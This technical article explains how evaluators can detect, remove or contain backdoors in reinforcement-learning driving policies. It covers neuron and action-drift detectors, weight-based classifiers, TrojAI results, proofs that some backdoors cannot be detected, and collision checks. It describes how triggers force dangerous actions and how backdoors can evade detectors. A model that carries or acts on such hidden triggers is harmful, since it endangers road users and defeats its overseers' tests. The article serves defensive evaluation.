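### Backdoors that cost little reward

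BIRD and SHINE both depend on the trigger causing failure. The two passing cars reduced the MetaDrive agent's return by 360 points. If the largest possible difference in return were 390 (an invented figure), a reconstructed trigger with the same effect would give a φ of −0.92, and BIRD would report a backdoor. If the road were clear and a forced left turn reduced the return by only 28 points, φ would be −0.07 and BIRD would report nothing, even though the same turn on a real road could kill someone the next time a truck is coming. *SHINE* explicitly regards an attack that doesn't greatly reduce the return as unsuccessful and not worth defending against.

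A backdoor in a mediocre policy can go undetected in the same way. If the policy normally earns only 60% of the largest possible difference, even a complete collapse in its performance gives a φ of −0.6. Chen and colleagues set the threshold of −0.9 for near-optimal policies and advise a more cautious one for others.

Measuring the forced turn itself reduces both problems, as it does in the search by simulated driving. Neural Cleanse doesn't use rewards, so its search gives a harmless-looking turn on an empty road the same weight as one that causes a crash.

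## Examining the network's activity and action probabilities

A search for the trigger can fail if the trigger is large, moves around or depends on several cars at once. An evaluator can instead look for side effects of a backdoor in the policy's neurons, action probabilities or weights. A check that works only while the trigger is in view can miss the backdoor before deployment, because the evaluator may never have shown the trigger to the policy.

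| Signal | What the evaluator needs | Must the trigger be in view? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of hidden neurons | The weights and many runs without the trigger | Yes |
| Action probabilities | The policy's outputs and clean reference runs | In the published tests, yes |
| Sensitivity to each input | The weights, ordinary observations, and other policies known to be clean or backdoored | No |
| Statistics of the weights | The weights and, usually, other policies known to be clean or backdoored | No |

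### Unusual activity in hidden neurons

Vyas and colleagues turned to neuron activity after an earlier defence by Bharti and colleagues failed. That defence filters each observation to remove anything unlike the observations from clean runs. It removed a white square from the corner of the Breakout screen, but not a trigger that looked like a missing tile in the game's wall. It also took several days to run, longer than the agent's training.

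The researchers based their own detector on the unusual neuron activity they had seen in the lava grid world. With the trigger in view, some neurons in the actor became much more active, and their activity varied more widely. The detector uses these changes as follows:

1. Run the policy through 10,000 episodes without the trigger and record the activity of 64 neurons in the actor.
2. For each neuron, find the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its activity.
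3. In a new episode, count the activity values that fall outside these ranges.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a fixed limit.

The limit is necessary because each neuron is outside its range 4% of the time even without a trigger, so about 2.6 of the 64 neurons are outside their ranges at a typical moment. The paper does not specify which layer of the actor the neurons belong to.

The detector caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without it. Its AUC was as high as 0.98, although the paper's introduction gives 0.96. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered episode higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Vyas and colleagues tried nine combinations of percentiles with 80 limits each and reported the best results, so new episodes might give slightly lower figures.

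The false alarms would be a serious problem on the road. If the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 drives, a detector with these error rates would raise about 300 false alarms for every correct one. An unfamiliar scene, such as the first snowfall of the year, could also produce unusual activity in a clean policy. Vyas and colleagues also trained a clean agent but don't report running the detector on it, so the detector may have responded partly to a rare arrangement of lava and not only to the backdoor.

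The researchers also classified whole episodes, so their figures do not show whether the alarm came before the agent stepped into the lava. They designed the detector for use during operation, when an alarm could transfer control to a human driver.

Before deployment, the detector cannot find a backdoor in runs that never include the trigger, but it is still useful in a paired test with candidate patterns. Suppose a candidate pattern appears when a policy is already about to make a legitimate left turn, and the action stays the same. A jump in the number of unusual neurons would still give the tester a reason to try the pattern in scenes where turning is dangerous.

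### Drift in the action probabilities

*BehaviorGuard* needs only the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. It compares them with the averages from clean runs, using a drift score for each moment:

D = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in the clean runs. The method adds a tiny constant to σₖ to avoid dividing by zero.

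Suppose a car can steer left, straight or right. In the clean runs, the average probabilities of these actions are 13%, 74% and 13%, with standard deviations of 26, 33 and 26 percentage points. The table gives the drift score at four moments. All the probabilities are invented.

| Moment | Left | Straight | Right | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight on | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Ordinary left turn | 90% | 8% | 2% | 6.5 |
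| Triggered left turn | 98% | 1% | 1% | 7.9 |
| Driving straight on, with a slight bias to the left | 12% | 83% | 5% | 0.1 |

For the triggered turn, the score is ½ × (3.27² + 2.21² + 0.46²), or about 7.9. This is only slightly higher than the score for an ordinary left turn because the formula does not include the scene. A slight bias to the left on a straight road even lowers the score, since it brings the probabilities closer to their overall averages.

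The method therefore judges a whole run instead of a single moment. It calculates two figures:

- **The average drift score.** With three actions, this is 1.5 over all the clean runs, because each squared term averages 1.
- **The tail statistic.** This is the share of moments with a rare drift score. The method estimates how common each score is and counts those below a limit, which it sets so that 5% of moments in clean runs count as rare.

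The method then converts each figure to a number of standard deviations above its clean average, adds the two, and divides the sum by √2. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than in 95% of clean runs.

Suppose a trigger forces a left turn during 5% of a run that would otherwise have gone straight. The average drift score rises by 0.05 × (7.9 − 0.2), or about 0.4. If the average has a standard deviation of 0.2 across clean runs, this is a rise of two standard deviations. If the tail statistic also rises by two standard deviations, the combined score is 4/√2, or about 2.8. With an alarm threshold of, say, 1.6, the method would flag the run.

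A route where ordinary left turns take up an extra 6% of the run would also raise the average by about 0.4. To avoid such false alarms, the evaluator should test the suspect policy on the same routes as the clean runs.

A threshold at the 95th percentile of clean runs flags about 5% of clean runs. In 100 independent runs, a clean policy would set off about five false alarms, and ten or more only about 3% of the time. An evaluator should therefore judge a policy by its number of alarms over many runs.

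### Whether a backdoor leaves a trace without its trigger

*BehaviorGuard* claims that backdoored policies show drift even when no trigger is present, because a backdoor works reliably only if the policy's action probabilities are biased. If this is true, an evaluator could detect a backdoor during ordinary test driving. But the published detection figures do not test the claim, because they measure how well the method recognises runs in which the trigger is active.

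The AUC was above 0.90 in four Atari games. For three games between two simulated players, the researchers compared 1,000 clean episodes with 1,000 triggered ones. They set the false-alarm rate at 1% and tested the method with and without a measure of how quickly the distribution of drift scores changes.

| Game | AUC, full method | Triggered episodes caught, full method | Triggered episodes caught, without the additional measure |
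|---|---|---|---|
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.98 | 92% | 52% |
| Sumo-Humans | 0.96 | 88% | 45% |
| Run-To-Goal | 0.97 | 90% | 50% |

The single-agent version described above does not include the additional measure. An agent's behaviour varies more when it has to respond to an opponent, which makes a backdoor harder to detect. Traffic could have a similar effect on a driving policy, so the single-agent version might perform worse on a busy road than in Atari games.

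Other evidence suggests that a backdoor may not leave a reliable trace when the trigger is absent. The method section of *BehaviorGuard* itself describes a backdoored policy as "indistinguishable from a clean model on benign inputs". *UNIDOOR* found no visible difference in neuron activity on ordinary inputs. In theory, a policy trained with *SleeperNets* can behave optimally in every scene without the trigger, so it doesn't need a bias in those scenes.

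A backdoor may also affect drift scores in an unexpected direction. In a plot for Breakout, the scores of backdoored policies were more spread out than those of clean ones, while in a sumo game they were more tightly clustered. A normal drift score in runs without the trigger is therefore weak evidence that a policy is clean.

The method takes little compute. Calibration took 19 minutes, and the check added about two and a half minutes to 1,000 episodes that otherwise took almost 14 minutes. But the researchers did not test attackers who try to keep the drift small, and they leave the extension to continuous actions for future work. That is hard to reconcile with their description of their two-player games as having continuous actions. If a driving policy outputs a probability distribution over steering angles, an evaluator could divide the angles into bands and add up the probability in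 each. This would not work for a policy that outputs only a single angle.

### How strongly each input affects the decision

Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, detect backdoors from the way a policy evaluates ordinary observations. They tested the method on agents from TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden backdoors. The programme's final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the procedure:

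1. Run the policy without the trigger and collect its observations.
2. For each observation, calculate how a tiny change to each input would alter the score of each action and the critic's estimate of value. Mathematicians call this table of derivatives a Jacobian.
3. Measure how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions.
4. Give all these numbers to a classifier trained on policies known to be clean or backdoored.

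Suppose a driving policy takes the distance to an oncoming car as an input. Bringing the car one metre closer might lower the left turn's score by 0.3 in a clean policy but only by 0.1 in a backdoored one. Both policies might still wait for the car to pass in every test, but the classifier could learn to recognise the weaker response.

The method is based on the idea that a backdoor distorts what the agent has learned about good and bad outcomes. In the lava world, a backdoored agent has received rewards for stepping into lava. In Reese and colleagues' example, lava squares lowered the clean agent's score for moving forward but did not lower the backdoored agent's.

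The classifier's AUC was 0.99 on the first set of lava agents and 0.98 on a second set with randomly placed lava, without tuning for the new task. This is the most encouraging result for testing before deployment, because the classifier needed no examples of the trigger in use. But the transfer was fairly narrow, since both tasks used similar grids and backdoors that made the agent enter lava. A classifier trained on such agents may not detect a backdoor that makes a car turn left.

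The method also needs the policy's weights, its critic and a large collection of other policies. Vyas and colleagues consider it impractical because few users have the resources to train the hundreds of driving policies needed to check one. The classifier could also wrongly flag a clean policy if its network design or training history is unlike those in the classifier's training data.

### What the TrojAI programme found

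IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI in 2019. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the tests. In each round, research teams received agents with known labels and submitted a detector. NIST then ran the detector on agents it had kept secret.

Four rounds covered reinforcement learning, using the environments that Ashcraft and colleagues describe. The first, in July 2023, used the lava world with a digital trigger. The table covers the three later rounds and comes from an analysis that included only detectors above a minimum performance level.

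| Task | Agents | Detectors included | Average AUC | Highest team average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly placed lava, August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Memory game with coloured walls, September 2024 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.981 |
| Three-wheeled robot car, October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.999 |

The robot car is the closest of these to a driving policy. It controlled its wheel speed continuously, so continuous actions do not prevent detection. However, the detectors' average accuracy fell from 94.7% on shallow networks to 84.4% on networks of the default depth. These averages exclude detectors that failed to reach the minimum, so they overstate how well a typical submission worked.

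A detector with a high AUC can still make many errors. For the memory game, Reese and colleagues report the detectors' accuracy separately for agents that always responded to the trigger and for the rest. Each group had 24 agents, matching the 24 backdoored and 24 clean agents that Ashcraft and colleagues describe. If the groups are the same, the detectors missed about 15% of the backdoored agents and wrongly flagged about 11% of the clean ones. Twelve of the 17 detectors misclassified the same agent.

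### Looking only at the weights

Some TrojAI detectors didn't run the agent. One team calculated simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean, the extremes and the standard deviation, and trained a classifier on them. This method had an AUC of 0.99 on the first lava round and 0.95 on the second. It took about 10 minutes to check all the agents in the first round and 17 minutes in the second.

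These networks were tiny compared with a modern driving model. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis is much less effective on large, complex networks, where a backdoor can consist of many small changes. In a round on object detectors, which are closer to a driving model's vision system, the same team's AUC was 0.75. Another weight-based method scored no more than 0.56, but the best competing method reached 0.93.

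Compression is another likely source of errors. Developers often remove less important weights from a network or store the weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster. Reese and colleagues warn that this can imitate or hide the signs of a backdoor. An evaluator should therefore ask for the uncompressed weights as well, or compare the policy with others compressed the same way.

The check is easier if the supplier adapted a published driving model. The evaluator can subtract the original weights from the supplier's weights and examine only the changes. According to Reese and colleagues, access to the original model made detection much easier in TrojAI. This method would miss a backdoor already in the published model, because the subtraction would cancel it out.

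One simple test doesn't require other policies for comparison. In many networks, the last layer has a row of weights for each possible output. If a trigger forces one output in every scene, the row for that output may accumulate unusually large positive weights. The evaluator sums each row and applies Dixon's Q test to the sums, dividing the gap between the suspected outlier and the nearest other sum by the full range.

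Suppose that the sums are 9.1 for left, 4.4 for right, 4.2 for straight and 3.9 for stop. The test gives:

Q = (9.1 − 4.4) / (9.1 − 3.9) = 0.90

For four values, a Q above about 0.83 is significant at the 5% level, so the left turn would look suspicious. The test assumes that the features entering the last layer are never negative. A clean policy might also have an outlier because it chooses one action much more often than the others. Reese and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from known clean and backdoored networks if such networks are available. They don't report results for this test on reinforcement-learning agents.

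### Finding a trustworthy clean reference

Nearly all these checks compare the suspect policy with a baseline the evaluator believes is clean. Some use runs of the same policy without the trigger, and others use separate policies.

Vyas and colleagues take the first approach. It requires relatively few resources, but the evaluator has to be sure the reference runs don't contain the trigger. Suppose the supplier provides the runs, and the trigger appears in 10% of the recorded moments, pushing a neuron above all its ordinary values. The 98th percentile would then fall within the triggered values, and only a fifth of the triggered values would count as unusual. Evaluators should therefore record their own runs in a simulator from an independent source.

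The description of *BehaviorGuard* leaves unclear which policy produces its reference runs. The method assumes that the user can't retrain a policy but can obtain statistics from clean runs or old logs. If those runs come from the suspect policy, any permanent bias becomes part of the reference and the method can't detect it. If they come from a different policy, the user must already have a clean one.

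Two clean policies can also drive differently. One might approach junctions cautiously while another pulls out as soon as there is a safe gap. A threshold based on many runs of the cautious policy would account for variation between its runs, but not for the difference between the two policies, so the actual false-alarm rate could be far higher than 5%.

An evaluator can measure the false-alarm rate by training several clean policies and testing each one against a reference built from the others. If none of five clean policies sets off an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5%, at the same confidence, would take 59 clean policies without an alarm.

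As with retraining, the comparison policies must come from an independent source, or they may share the backdoor.

The reference policy will usually be weaker than the supplier's or handle a narrower task, because an evaluator who could train a trustworthy policy that drives as well as the supplier's could use that one instead. For example, a policy trained only to make left turns at a few simulated junctions would be much cheaper than a complete driving system. It could still provide a useful comparison at those junctions, as long as the evaluator doesn't treat every difference in skill as a sign of tampering.

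## Combining the results and deciding whether to deploy

A single alarm from a backdoor test is weak evidence, because backdoored policies are probably rare and the tests also flag some clean ones. Suppose that 1 policy in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a test flags 90% of backdoored policies and 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 policies, the test would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. A flagged policy would then have about a 1.8% chance (90 in 5,085) of having a backdoor.

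The same calculation is quicker with odds. An alarm is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely from a backdoored policy as from a clean one, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 18:

1/999 × 18 = 0.018, a probability of 1.8%

1/999 × 18 × 18 = 0.324, a probability of about 25%

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure, and nobody appears to have measured how common backdoored driving policies are. The table adds a starting figure of 1 in 10, which an evaluator might choose for a supplier who refuses to share any training records.

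| Test results | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One test, no alarm | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| One alarm | 1.8% | 67% |
| Two independent alarms | 25% | 97% |
| Three independent alarms | 85% | 99.8% |

Whether 1.8% is too high depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose rejecting a clean policy wastes $2 million and deploying a backdoored one costs $1 billion in crashes and recalls. Rejecting a policy is then cheaper whenever the chance of a backdoor is above about 0.2%. One alarm is therefore enough to hold the policy back, even though the alarm is probably false. One clean result is not enough to accept a policy from the distrusted supplier, because the remaining risk is still 1.2%.

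### Tests that make the same mistakes

Multiplying by 18 twice is valid only if the tests' errors are independent, and they often aren't when the tests use the same reference data. The checks on neurons and on action probabilities (see "Examining the network's activity and action probabilities") both compare a policy with clean runs, so if those runs are unrepresentative, both checks may flag the same clean policy. Suppose half of the clean policies that set off one test also set off the other. Then 2.5% of clean policies set off both, instead of 0.25%, and the chance of a backdoor after two alarms is about 3% instead of 25%.

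Different tests can also miss the same backdoors. Neural Cleanse and SHINE both look for a pattern of fixed shape and position (see "Reconstructing the pattern from the trained policy"), so both would probably miss a trigger made of two passing cars. Two independent tests that each miss 10% of backdoors will together miss only 1%, but that rises to 10% if both miss the same ones. In one TrojAI round, most of the detectors misclassified the same agent. Reese and colleagues call redundant defences a critical insight of that programme, but a second detector adds redundancy only if it fails in different cases.

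An evaluator should combine different kinds of evidence, such as recalculated rewards, a patch search on the weights and paired driving tests. These can still share a weakness if they all depend on the supplier's simulator.

A forced turn that the tester can repeat on new scenes is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than another alarm. Suppose testers can produce one in 90% of backdoored policies but in only 1 of 10,000 clean ones (both figures are invented). Producing one then multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 9,000, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 90%.

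### Findings and responses

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Complete records that match the recalculated rewards, no forced turns and no unexplained alarms | Accept for limited use |
| One or more alarms, but no turn that the tester can reproduce | Investigate with new clean references and a test that relies on different evidence |
| No alarms, but the supplier withholds the training records | Investigate further, and retrain from trusted parts if the records never arrive |
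| Altered rewards, actions or simulator code, even if the policy drives well | Retrain from trusted parts |
| A pattern forces turns in the suspect policy but not in clean ones | Reject the policy and examine everything else from the same source |
| A pattern forces turns in clean policies too | Reject the policy as unsafe, without concluding that anyone tampered with it |
| Forced turns only on empty roads | Reject the policy, because a longer exposure or different traffic could make the same turn dangerous |

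Limited use means that the agent drives only on the kinds of road, in the weather and at the speeds that the tests covered, with an independent collision check switched on. The tests have to be repeated whenever the agent's weights change.

The software tools must be trustworthy, as well as the data. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that a compromised build system, which turns source code into the program that runs, can silently reinsert a removed backdoor. It recommends reproducible builds, in which separate parties build the same source and get identical files. A developer who retrains with clean data on the supplier's software image has skipped this step.

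### What an evaluator can claim

"The policy has no backdoor" is a claim that no set of tests can support. A defensible statement for the policy in the junction example might read:

> The testers ran policy version 4.2 with each of 1,000 printed patterns in 300 simulated scenes with oncoming traffic, and it made no forced left turns. The scenes covered 40 junctions in daylight. The testers had the weights but not the training records. They did not test night driving, patterns wider than one metre or triggers made of vehicle movements.

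The statement should also give the file's hash, the source of the simulator and clean policies, each test's false-alarm rate, and any searches that found nothing.

The 1% bound from 300 scenes without a forced turn applies to a single pattern chosen in advance. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 patterns at once, the tester can allow each pattern only a 0.005% chance of a misleading result, which raises the bound for each pattern to 1 − 0.00005^(1/300), or about 3.2%.

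### Backdoors that no practical test can find

An agent could pass every test and still have a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest company hired to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe.

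One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer when small details of the input contain a valid signature. A tester who can only query the classifier would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which its answer differs from the original's. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.

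Another construction is undetectable even to a tester who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers the method needs with specially prepared ones. Telling the prepared numbers from random ones would require solving a problem believed to be intractable. The proof covers simple networks built on randomly chosen features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the argument to backdoors made by altering the weights of standard image classifiers, again under a cryptographic assumption.

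These proofs cover classifiers, not policies trained by reinforcement learning. They also assume that the attacker controls the random numbers or the weights. An untrusted supplier of a finished policy has that control, so a buyer can't rule out such a backdoor from clean test results. The buyer could supply the random numbers, but would then need proof that the supplier used them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this proof takes considerably more work than honest training.

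Defenders are in a better position against ordinary data tampering, where the attacker can alter records but not the training program. Goldwasser and colleagues write that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because of defences such as spectral signatures. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for backdoors that enter training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many correctly labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

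Kaneko tested this on four language models with triggers made of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one number, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both the backdoored models and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

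The result does not guarantee that an evaluator will find a backdoor, because it concerns reconstructing the rule from representative examples with and without the trigger, and an evaluator may have no triggered examples before deployment. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the defender had to obtain examples by searching the backdoored model. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two pieces of text, but most runs failed when it consisted of ten. The proof also assumes a fixed source of training inputs, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy's actions change its inputs, so applying the result to a driving policy is an extrapolation.

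### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that is impossible to detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Its method runs the suspect model on random inputs instead of the input that matters, then works out the answer for that input from the results.

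Suppose a simple lane-keeping model should steer back by 2 degrees for every metre the car is off centre, but an attacker has made it steer by 40 degrees at exactly 0.731 metres. The defender queries the model at two random positions, 0.2 and 1.1 metres, and gets 0.4 and 2.2 degrees. A straight line through these two points gives the correct 1.46 degrees at 0.731 metres. Repeating this with other random positions and taking the median protects against an occasional bad output.

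The defence works because the attacker can't corrupt most of the model's answers without ruining its ordinary accuracy. Adding a little random noise to the input is less secure, since an attacker can corrupt every input near the chosen one.

The calculation also requires knowing that the correct answers lie on a line. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain other simple functions. Nobody has shown that the correct steering for a camera image has such a structure, and there is no obvious way to tell from two random street scenes whether a truck is coming at a particular junction.

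### Filtering the observation

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, filter what the policy sees. The defender first collects observations in an environment known to have no trigger and calculates the directions in which they vary. The filter keeps the d directions with the most variation, u₁ to u_d, and discards the rest:

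s′ = Σᵢ₌₁ᵈ uᵢ(uᵢ · s)

In one test using a Boxing game, each observation was a list of 32 numbers from the game's memory. The trigger changed an unused number from 0 to 255. Because that number never varied in clean play, the filter set it back to 0 and the policy behaved normally.

The method comes with a guarantee. Compared with the best policy, the filtered one loses at most:

L / (1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

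D is the number of inputs, and each λ is the variance of clean observations in one discarded direction. L limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change with its input, and ε is the error from having a limited number of clean samples. The required number of samples grows with D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²). With γ at 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ alone is 100 million, so the guarantee is little help in choosing a sample size.

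Far fewer samples were enough in the experiments. Bharti and colleagues used at most 40 for Boxing and 36,864 for Breakout, where the trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel square. With enough samples, the filtered policies did as well under the trigger as the unfiltered ones did without it. Keeping too many or too few directions reduced performance. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) reports full recovery with 8 clean samples in radio-network control, under the same assumption about the trigger.

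The main obstacle on a road is the assumption that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. A poster on a lamp post has edges and colours like those of ordinary signs, so much of it would probably pass through the filter. A trigger made of two passing cars certainly could, because cars pass one another in clean driving. Bharti and colleagues suggest collecting clean data by test-driving a car in a closed facility for a few days. If no cyclist appeared there, the filter might later blur or remove part of a real cyclist.

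The amount of computation is another problem. A stack of four 84-by-84-pixel images has 28,224 inputs, and applying the filter as a full matrix takes about 800 million multiplications per decision. An image with 3 million inputs would take 9 trillion. In *BehaviorGuard*'s timing test, 1,000 episodes took 77 minutes with the filter and 14 minutes without it, after 56 minutes of preparation.

### Retraining and monitoring

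*BehaviorGuard* also compares this filter with retraining and with its own method of correcting actions during use. The table shows average returns.

| Protection | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Pong, no trigger | Pong, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Direct retraining with PPO | 435 | 309 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Filtering the observation | 212 | 221 | Not reported | Not reported |
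| *BehaviorGuard* | 465 | 518 | 18.5 | 18.2 |

The filter halved the ordinary Breakout return, contrary to Bharti and colleagues' results. This may be partly because it had too little clean data: in the timing test, it had at most 20,000 observations to learn from. Like *BehaviorGuard*'s other comparisons with rival methods, this one is only a rough guide.

Retraining repaired most of the damage in Breakout but almost none in Pong, where it also made the agent worse at ordinary play. Fine-tuning on clean data did little to remove the backdoors in the *BAFFLE* and *BIRD* experiments. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent. Fine-tuning on trusted data can still be worth trying, but the evaluator has to test the result as a new policy.

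*BehaviorGuard* starts correcting actions once its drift score has been high for five steps in a row. Until the score falls, it replaces about half of the policy's actions with the usual action at the same time step in clean runs. This is risky on a road because the usual action 12 seconds into a drive may be to go straight, even if the car now needs to brake or turn.

*PolicyGuard* checks each step as it happens, using only the observations and actions. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. The model's uncertainty rises when an observation and action are unlike anything in those episodes. Because the model takes a complete episode as input, *PolicyGuard* attaches endings from recorded episodes to the current one and combines the resulting uncertainties.

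*PolicyGuard* had an average AUC of about 0.86, both for patches and for triggers made of an opponent's movements. It did slightly better on backdoors written as a separate "if the trigger appears, fail" program, while methods that search for a trigger did no better than guessing. Against Q-Incept, which keeps its altered rewards within normal limits, *PolicyGuard* caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of ordinary steps.

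At that rate, a car that makes ten decisions a second would get about one false alarm every second. If errors at successive steps were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every 100 seconds, but would catch only 42% of triggered turns within their first three steps. The errors probably aren't independent, because an unusual scene lasts for several steps. The researchers tested only the first four steps after the trigger. They chose this limit because agents typically needed at least seven bad steps to fail in Atari games and ten in the two-player games, but a car pulling out in front of traffic may have less time.

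*PolicyGuard* only detects the problem, so something else has to choose a safe action. *Plan2Cleanse* uses short simulations to choose one when an opponent's moves resemble a trigger it has already found. This raised a backdoored humanoid's win rate from 35% to 53%. The method needs a simulator while the agent is running, and it doesn't protect against triggers its earlier search missed.

### An independent collision check

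A collision check ignores the reason for a turn and asks whether the turn is safe. At the junction, the oncoming car is 40 metres away at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, and will arrive in 2.9 seconds. Suppose that the waiting car needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane and that the check adds a margin of 1 second. It then vetoes any turn for which:

distance / speed < 4 + 1

Since 2.9 is less than 5, the car stays where it is, even if the policy commands a left turn at every step. Once the oncoming car has passed and the road is clear, the check allows the turn, so the pattern on the lamp post has had no effect on the outcome.

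The veto works only if the check has its own accurate information. If the policy and the check both rely on the supplier's camera network to locate other vehicles, a trigger that makes the network miss the oncoming car defeats both. The check should use separate software and preferably a different sensor, such as radar. It must also measure the oncoming car's speed. A check that assumed 50 km/h would calculate that a car 75 metres away would arrive in 5.4 seconds and would allow the turn, but a car travelling at 80 km/h would arrive in 3.4 seconds.

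A motorcycle hidden behind the oncoming car is harder to deal with. The check has to treat the hidden area as occupied until its sensors have a clear view of it. It also has to act before the turning car enters the lane, since a veto halfway through the turn could stop that car in the path of traffic.

A forced turn onto an empty road would pass the check, even if it took the car the wrong way down a one-way street. Catching such a turn requires separate checks on the route, the road layout and pedestrians.

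An agent that requires a longer gap between oncoming cars waits more. If the cars arrive at random, one every 6 seconds on average, 43% of the gaps are longer than 5 seconds and 26% are longer than 8 seconds.

The check is easy to test without knowing any trigger. The tester replaces the policy with a program that always commands a left turn and runs it through the dangerous scenes. A collision exposes a fault in the check. The tester should vary the speed, visibility and sensor faults, and count how often the check blocks safe turns. Waymo could test its onboard trajectory check the same way.

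### Rules and standards

UN Regulation 155, which governs vehicle cybersecurity in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, requires manufacturers to have a certified cybersecurity management system, to identify and manage risks from suppliers, and to test their security measures. These duties would cover a driving policy bought from another company, but the regulation sets no specific test for poisoned training data or backdoored networks.

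ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in 2024, deals with AI safety in road vehicles and covers training data more directly. Developers who follow it must specify, verify and maintain their datasets and support their safety claims with evidence. It focuses on errors and inadequate performance, so a developer also needs a cybersecurity process that addresses deliberate tampering.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems mention data poisoning and model poisoning. These requirements don't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. But lawmakers must take the requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

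The UN forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on global rules for automated driving. The draft called for a safety management system, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe). A manufacturer has to check which rules are in force where its cars will operate. Where a safety case is required, it should include a list of the patterns, scenes and training records the evaluator examined.
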